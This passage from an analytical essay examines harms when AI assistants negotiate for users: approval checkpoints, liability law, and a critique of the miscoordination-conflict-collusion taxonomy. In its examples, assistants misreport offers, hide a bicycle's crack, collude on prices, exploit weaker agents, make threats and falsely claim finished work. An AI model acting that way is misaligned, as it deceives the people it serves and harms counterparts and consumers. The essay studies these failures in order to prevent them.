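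Many people still want to stay involved. In the multi-party negotiations of *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 44% of participants preferred an AI that advised them and only 19% preferred one that acted for them, even though delegating to the AI produced the highest gains. The practical task is to place a few checkpoints where they are most useful.

A program can reliably enforce a spending limit, but a limit would have let the second snowboard through. People also hesitate to set firm rules. Yan let one group decide in advance whether the agent could spend, send, delete or read private information, and they chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved 67% of the overreach, compared with 40% among people who had to approve everything. For the lounge pass, the figures were 61% and 32%. Perhaps setting rules made the first group feel protected. The comparison is imperfect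 because some people in that group joined later and were not randomly assigned.

A signed payment mandate is a real checkpoint if it covers an exact basket, but if it only sets limits, the user signs before anyone knows which item, seller or price it will cover. A mandate for "a snowboard for under $100" would have authorised the duplicate.

**Review above a threshold.** Suppose reviewing a purchase takes 30 seconds, which the user values at $0.25, and 2% of the assistant's purchases turn out to be worthless. If she catches half of these, review saves her 1% of the price on average, so it is worth her time for purchases above $25. If constant prompts wear her down and she catches only one in 20, review saves 0.1% and is worth her time only above $250. Asking less often can therefore make each review more valuable. The threshold should also apply to the running total, or ten purchases of $20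 will go unreviewed.

Besides price, irreversibility is a sensible trigger for asking the user to approve an action. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that approval prompts should show whether an action can be undone. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its developer platform appeared irreversible, so asking about those would rarely interrupt anybody. The share is probably higher when assistants deal with other people, because accepting an offer creates an obligation and a disclosed secret can't be taken back.

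**Cooling-off periods.** *Choose Your Agent* suggests a window in which users can veto what an agent has done. EU law already gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases from businesses, so they could usually return a duplicate snowboard bought from a shop. This right doesn't cover private sales, where a long window would hurt sellers because a buyer's assistant could agree to buy three bicycles and then cancel two. A one-hour window would limit this and still let an attentive user undo a blunder, but it wouldn't help a user who can't tell that she got a poor price.

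**Shared logs.** If both users could read a log of the messages between their assistants, they could catch an assistant that reported an offer nobody made. The log should contain only those messages. If it also included the assistants' private instructions, the buyer could see that the seller would accept $30. Few people would read the log after an ordinary sale, but a program could check the assistant's summary against it before the user approves the deal, and either user could consult it in a dispute.

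### Who answers for a bad deal

When two assistants make a bad deal, one of the users bears the loss unless the law shifts it to someone else, such as the company behind an assistant.

In the United States, the user would often be bound by a contract their assistant made. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual reviewed the terms. The Act also lets a person cancel if they make an error while dealing with someone else's program and the program gave them no chance to correct it. It is much less clear that this protection helps when the user's own software made the error.

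Whether a contract is valid does not settle whether the user can recover the loss from the assistant's maker. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) sees major gaps in this area of liability, especially for AI model developers.

EU lawmakers wrote their consumer rules for human buyers, the law professor Christoph Busch argues in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a July 2026 paper for the think tank CERRE. Online shops must get consumers to acknowledge explicitly that placing an order means paying, usually by pressing a labelled button. It is unresolved whether an assistant can give that acknowledgement for its user. If it can't, customers may not be bound by purchases their assistants make. Busch also finds that existing rules give little guidance on how to divide a loss between the consumer, the assistant's provider and the trader. He wants lawmakers to settle when such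 contracts are valid, and to treat assistants that confirm every step with the user differently from those that act alone.

In 2017, software on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine traded with the software of a firm called B2C2 at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. A human trader who knowingly takes advantage of such an obvious mistake risks losing the contract. In 2020, the majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal instead considered what B2C2's programmer had known when writing the software, found no guilty knowledge, and ruled against Quoine. A dissenting judge would have supplied the human check that both firms had removed, by asking what an honest trader would have thought on seeing the price.

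In the UK, the October joint statement on personal agents came from the DRCF, the forum where the competition, finance, privacy and communications regulators coordinate. On 16 November, the DRCF (2026) published a letter in which the four regulators told ministers what they expect of firms that launch such agents. Two weeks later, the financial regulator published examples of good and poor practice and said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*).

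None of this creates a new liability regime. The competition authority doesn't favour sweeping new rules, according to Bristows' *AI agents are starting to act for consumers*. Reed Smith explains that it does expect businesses to have people regularly review how their agents handle prices, refunds and complaints, and to correct problems quickly. This kind of checkpoint suits a shop, whose staff can look for patterns across thousands of deals, but a household that makes three purchases a month has too few for a pattern to show.

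Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to those who deploy their systems, and that responsibility should lie with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. On that principle, the provider should pay when an assistant ignores its user's limit of $80, because only the provider could have fixed the fault. The user would normally pay for a second snowboard, and a seller whose assistant lied about a crash would be liable to the buyer.

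People also assign blame outside the courts. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) found that people consider an unfair offer even less acceptable from a machine acting for someone than from a person. Users therefore can't count on the other party to blame the software.

Approval prompts complicate liability because a provider can cite the user's click as consent. If courts accepted every click as an informed decision, users would have to pay for mistakes the prompt had not shown them, and providers would have less reason to improve the prompt.

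## How far miscoordination, conflict and collusion cover assistant harms

When assistants make a bad deal with each other, anyone who has to divide the loss or prevent another such deal needs to know what kind of failure it was. Hammond and colleagues classify these failures as miscoordination, conflict or collusion. They designed these categories for AI agents of every kind, so the categories may not cover all the harms that worry people about assistants.

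### Three questions to ask of any case

The definitions come down to three questions:

1. Did the users rank the possible outcomes identically?
2. Did the result lie off the Pareto frontier, so that one user could have done better without the other doing worse?
3. Did cooperation between the assistants cost a third party?

If the result lies off the Pareto frontier, another outcome would have been better for at least one user and no worse for the other. The failure is miscoordination if the users ranked the outcomes identically and conflict if they didn't. Collusion is separate, because a result can suit both users perfectly and still harm somebody else.

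Collusion requires a setting where competition is desirable, as well as a cost to a third party. If Rita's and Robert's assistants book the last table in a restaurant, another diner goes without, but this isn't collusion because nobody wanted the two assistants to compete for the table. Somebody has to judge whether competition is desirable in a given setting.

| Case | Identical rankings? | Off the frontier? | Third party pays? | Category |
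|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed meeting: five hours suited both users equally, but their assistants chose different ones | Yes | Yes | No | Miscoordination |
| Lost sale: the bicycle goes unsold although the limits were $30 and $80 | No | Yes | No | Conflict |
| Mutual threats: both assistants carry out damaging complaints | No | Yes | No | Conflict |
| Successful threat: a shop pays a groundless $100 claim to avoid a campaign of complaints | No | No | No | None |
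| Poor price: a weak assistant sells the bicycle for $42 instead of $55 | No | No | No | None |
| Deceived assistant: the buyer pays $55 for a bicycle with a hidden crack, worth $40 to him | No | No | No | None |
| High prices: two sellers' agents both hold out for $80 | No | Not for the sellers | Yes | Collusion |
| Unseen deal: no person saw the terms before they bound both users | Depends | Depends | Depends | Any or none |

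Whether an outcome is on the Pareto frontier can depend on whose interests we count. High prices benefit the sellers but drive some customers away. If we count the customers too, the lost sales put the outcome off the frontier, so the same event is collusion among the sellers and conflict in the market as a whole.

Three of the eight cases have no category at all. In each of them, one user does badly and the other does well.

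### Why a poor price is not conflict

The argument that exploitation escapes the triad has three premises:

1. Conflict is an outcome of a mixed-motive setting that lies off the Pareto frontier.
2. If two users care only about price, every sale between their reservation prices lies on the frontier.
3. In pure exploitation, having the weaker assistant changes only the price, which stays between the two reservation prices.

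Pure exploitation is therefore not conflict, however unfair the price. It isn't miscoordination either, because the seller wants a high price and the buyer wants a low one. It isn't collusion, because it harms nobody outside the sale.

The first premise is Hammond and colleagues' definition. The second holds because any other price would make one user better off and the other worse off by the same amount, and cancelling the sale would hurt both.

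Real cases are most likely to violate the third premise, because a weak assistant can also waste some of the gain. When Liang and Xu had agents negotiate supply contracts, the agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and would have captured 95.4% of the available gain if delay had not reduced it. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideally rational bargainers, and the delay wasted 21% to 34% of the gain.

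The value lost to delay counts as conflict, because both sides would have done better by making the same deal sooner. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since even ideal bargainers with private information sometimes need a second round. The definition of conflict doesn't cover how the two sides divided what was left.

This leads to some odd results. Selling the bicycle for $55 on Thursday is conflict if both users would have preferred a sale tonight at $60. Selling it for $31 is not conflict, even though the seller gets $24 less than she would from an even split.

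### If exploited users stop trading

A defender of the triad can answer that exploitation eventually turns into conflict. People who expect a bad price stay away, so worthwhile trades don't happen. Hammond and colleagues describe a similar process using the economist George Akerlof's example of used cars, in which a buyer who can't trust sellers may refuse even a good car.

Suppose that listing the bicycle takes the seller an hour, which she values at $15. With equal assistants, she would gain $25 from the sale and end up $10 ahead. With a weak assistant that gets only $42, she would gain $12 and end up $3 behind. If she knows this, she doesn't list the bicycle, and she and the buyer lose $35 between them, which counts as conflict.

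But the conflict is her staying away, not the low price. If she doesn't know that her assistant is weak, she lists the bicycle, sells it for $42 and ends up $3 worse off than if she hadn't listed it. That outcome is still on the frontier, because any change that helped her would make the buyer worse off.

The reply therefore works only for users who notice that they are being exploited. In Project Deal, Anthropic's staff marketplace, people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. Users who don't notice exploitation won't leave because of it, so miscoordination, conflict and collusion don't cover the cases where users can't protect themselves.

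### Inequality under another heading

Hammond and colleagues do discuss unequal agents when they cover ethics. They also mention exploitation under safety, where they warn of "huge advantages" for people who deploy agents that can learn another agent's weaknesses. Under governance, they suggest that governments could subsidise access to AI.

These passages all discuss what multi-agent risks imply for other fields, and none of them classifies exploitation as a failure mode. A tester who wrote one test for each failure mode would check whether the assistants' actions matched, whether possible gains were lost, and whether rivals kept prices high. Nothing would prompt the tester to compare what the two users received.

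Hammond and colleagues also group failures that come from an agent's incompetence or vulnerability with the risk factors. This grouping is reasonable for an assistant that reveals its user's budget when asked. It fits less well when both assistants are competent but one is slightly better, because a developer could improve both without narrowing the gap.

The best defence of "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" is that it deliberately studies efficiency. It states that its perspective is mainly technical and that this is limited. It can call an outcome bad without deciding what anybody deserves if the outcome falls short of the Pareto frontier, meaning that one person could have had more without the other having less. A category for unfair prices would require a view on what a fair price is.

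They do point to the long literature on bargaining solutions, which proposes principles for dividing a gain. But they cite it as a way to prevent clashes between incompatible demands, and they note that the idea of a single right solution is contentious.

This defence applies to the authors, but not to anyone who uses the triad as a complete list of harms. Hammond has since gone beyond the triad. He and Iason Gabriel, who led the 2024 book on assistants, co-wrote *Agentic Inequality* with Sharp and others. The paper says that differences in agents' capabilities could lead directly to worse outcomes for the weaker party in a negotiation.

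### Threats that work and lies that pay

A successful threat, like a poor price, falls outside miscoordination, conflict and collusion because it moves money from one party to the other without any overall loss. When the shop gives in and pays $100, the customer gains exactly what the shop loses.

Hammond and colleagues nevertheless list coercion and extortion as instances of conflict, including threats to reveal private information and attacks that limit what another AI system can do. Threats that somebody carries out usually do count as conflict, because they damage the victim and often leave the attacker worse off too. A threat that works immediately counts only if we include what people spend on making threats and guarding against them. Suppose the shop pays a lawyer $20 before giving in. Both sides would then have preferred an immediate payment of $110, so the result is conflict. It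 is odd that the lawyer's bill makes this a conflict when the $100 payment alone would not.

A lie about goods can also lead to an efficient outcome in this sense. Suppose a buyer would pay $80 for a sound bicycle but only $40 for one with a cracked frame. The seller's assistant hides the crack, and the buyer's assistant pays $55. The buyer is $15 worse off than if he had bought nothing, but a lower price or a cancelled sale would cost the seller money, so the outcome is on the frontier. Hammond and colleagues treat information asymmetries as a cause of failure and discuss deception under that heading.

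Reid and colleagues, in their framework for the Australian government, treat deceptive bargaining as a separate failure mode. It includes claiming to have finished a job that isn't finished and building trust to betray it when the stakes are highest. Another example is finding a flaw in the other side's agent and building a plan around it, which they consider most feasible when one agent is more capable or better informed. This last tactic is close to exploitation, although an assistant can get a better price without finding a specific flaw.

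### Strict miscoordination is rare

Different users seldom rank all outcomes the same way. The missed call between Ana and Ben counts as miscoordination because neither minded which of the five hours they used. If Ana had even slightly preferred mornings and Ben afternoons, the strict definition would classify it as conflict.

Hammond and colleagues sensibly relax the definition of miscoordination to include agents with nearly identical aims, but they don't say how similar the aims must be. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* uses the term more broadly. It applies "miscoordination" to agents that pursue different tasks and settle into stable behaviour that is worse overall, which counts as conflict under Hammond and colleagues' definitions.

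Whether a harm is labelled miscoordination, conflict or collusion matters because the label suggests a remedy. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing groups of AI agents, calls miscoordination a "proper failure", in which agents don't reach their objectives, and recommends shared protocols and better error handling to address it. It regards conflict and collusion as consequences of the agents' incentives, which can persist despite safety training.

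A developer who classifies the dispute between Tuesday and Thursday as miscoordination might fix the date format but leave Ben's assistant with an incentive to claim that he is busy on Tuesday. Exploitation isn't strictly a failure in this sense either, because the stronger assistant did what its user wanted.

### Lost checkpoints make every category worse

A deal that users don't see is hard to classify because it may be harmless. If two assistants agree on $55 for a bicycle and both users would have accepted that price, neither user has lost anything.

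The absence of a person makes other harms less likely to be stopped. A person might ask whether "5/6" means May or June, or offer a compromise when a $50 gain is about to be lost. A shopkeeper might refuse to join in as prices gradually rise, and a seller might wonder why her assistant lowered the price to $42 so quickly.

People making threats may deliberately remove a human check. Hammond and colleagues point out that some commitments are believable only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand the decision to an AI. They also expect agents that act autonomously to have a competitive advantage over systems that keep a human in the loop.

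Human oversight doesn't guarantee protection. In an example from the same report, an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane in Iraq in 2003, killing both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it instead.

### What the chapter on assistants leaves out

The five areas in Hughes and colleagues' chapter on cooperation cover some of the harms that miscoordination, conflict and collusion leave out. Hughes and colleagues give inequality its own heading, and under commitment they warn that an assistant that binds itself first may get its way at the other user's expense, whether or not any gain is wasted. The five areas therefore cover both the poor price and the successful threat.

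The chapter does not discuss price collusion, either in its five headings or in its text. The closest passages are one about software that buys up tickets for resale, which undermines fair pricing, and a general warning about "market distortion". Neither involves rival sellers keeping their prices high together.

The likely reason is that the chapter treats cooperation mainly as something to encourage. Two sellers tempted to undercut each other face one of the collective action problems it describes, except that here society does best if they defect. The chapter also expresses hope that assistants will help people, firms and countries find many more binding agreements, possibly enforced by automated contracts, but firms could use the same tools to fix prices.

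Hughes and colleagues have no heading for price collusion, but this isn't a mistake, because they say their list isn't exhaustive. Their general question, whether assistants that serve their own users are also good for society, easily covers it. They also have no heading for sales that fail because of private information, although they ask how assistants can understand each other when users want to keep their preferences private.

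Sharp and colleagues cover the main gap on each side. In the same paragraph, they warn about worse outcomes for the weaker party and say that pricing algorithms could learn to collude tacitly.

### Adding a category for unfair division

One way to repair the triad is to add a fourth failure mode for outcomes that are efficient but lopsided. Some existing lists include something similar. Alongside tacit collusion, Huang and colleagues list the exploitation of an information advantage, in which an agent uses private information to benefit itself and makes things worse for other agents or for the shared objective. Harm to other agents is enough to meet this definition, so a case can count even if the outcome is efficient. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) also names growing disparities as a risk alongside collusion, on the grounds that competition favours those who start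 with the most ability and power.

The difficulty is choosing a baseline. An even split isn't obviously right if ten similar bicycles are for sale in town. Nor is the outcome when both sides use the same model, since two copies can divide a gain very unevenly, as they did in Liang and Xu's study.

A tester can avoid part of this problem by running each sale twice and swapping the assistants between runs. Suppose the bicycle sells for $42 when the seller has the weak assistant and $68 when she has the strong one. The difference is $26, so the better assistant was worth $13 on average to whoever had it. The tester can measure this advantage without defining a fair price, but somebody still has to decide how large an advantage is acceptable.

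This repair would change testing the most, because testers would have to record what each user gained in both roles and against stronger and weaker counterparts. Sharp and colleagues propose a similar measure that compares agents from different capability tiers in controlled strategic encounters.

The tester should also vary how the counterpart behaves. In the price negotiations of Zhang and colleagues, every model gained less when the counterpart's messages contained informative cues. Friendly messages led the models to concede too much. A single score would also hide problems like those of GLM-5.1, which gained the most from the deals it completed but committed critical violations.

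The new category would help less with recording incidents. A single sale at $42 doesn't show what price a better assistant would have got, and the seller has no reason to complain. The gap would be visible only in a large collection of prices, sorted by which model each side used.

### Treating checkpoints as a risk factor

The absence of a human check could instead count as one of the conditions that make failures more likely. Reid and colleagues already treat a similar condition, agents acting faster than people can review, as a risk factor rather than a failure in itself. They also warn organisations that a system built for human customers changes once a customer sends an agent, because the organisation doesn't control that agent.

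To measure the effect, a tester could run the same negotiation with no approval, with an attentive reviewer, and with a tired reviewer who accepts nearly everything. The tester could then repeat the runs with a person on the other side. Comparing the results would show which harms each checkpoint reduces, and by how much.

An incident form would need a few extra fields, which could record who saw the terms before they became binding, what information that person had, whether the counterpart also had a person involved, and whether anybody could still undo the deal. To tell whether unseen deals go wrong more often, the recorder would also need to know how many unseen deals went well.

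Some people would object that this understates the problem. They may think it wrong for two programs to settle an eviction without any person considering the tenant, even if a person would have made the same decision, because the lack of human review is a harm in itself. This objection is weak when the programs are negotiating the sale of a used bicycle, so a classification might need to treat a few kinds of decision differently.

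### Sorting by who bears the loss

The most radical way to repair the division into miscoordination, conflict and collusion is to set aside the agents' incentives and look at who ended up worse off. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, propose classifying victims as well as harms, and recording how long each harm lasts and whether it is reversible. *AgentDoG* (2026), a framework for diagnosing unsafe behaviour by AI agents, classifies consequences, with separate categories for financial harm, unfair allocation and failures that lead to missed opportunities.

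For assistants, a short version is enough:

| Who bears the loss | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both users | Missed meeting, lost sale, mutual threats |
| One user | Successful threat, poor price, deceived assistant |
| People outside the deal | High prices between sellers' agents |

Classifying cases by who bears the loss covers every case with a loss, including the three that miscoordination, conflict and collusion leave out. Unseen deals are classified the same way. This suits courts and insurers, who need to know whom to compensate.

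"Loss" is a much less useful category for a tester because it groups cases whose causes need different fixes, such as a weak assistant, bad instructions and fraud. It also needs a baseline, as unfair division does. For example, the seller who got $42 gained $12 compared with no sale but lost $13 compared with having an equal assistant.

The gain for incident records is larger if the records don't come only from the companies that run the agents. Reid and colleagues note that price collusion usually benefits the organisation that deploys the agent, at consumers' expense. A shop whose agent keeps prices high has no reason to report it, so a regulator or consumer group would have to look for such cases.

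The three repairs are compatible. A tester could keep the triad, swap the assistants to measure exploitation, and vary the checkpoints. An incident form could first record who lost and how much, then which people saw the deal. The labels "miscoordination" and "conflict" are better left to an investigator, because users often can't apply them. The bicycle buyer knows he would have paid $80, but not whether the seller would have accepted. If her lowest price was $30, their failure to agree was conflict, and if it was $90, both assistants were right to walk away.
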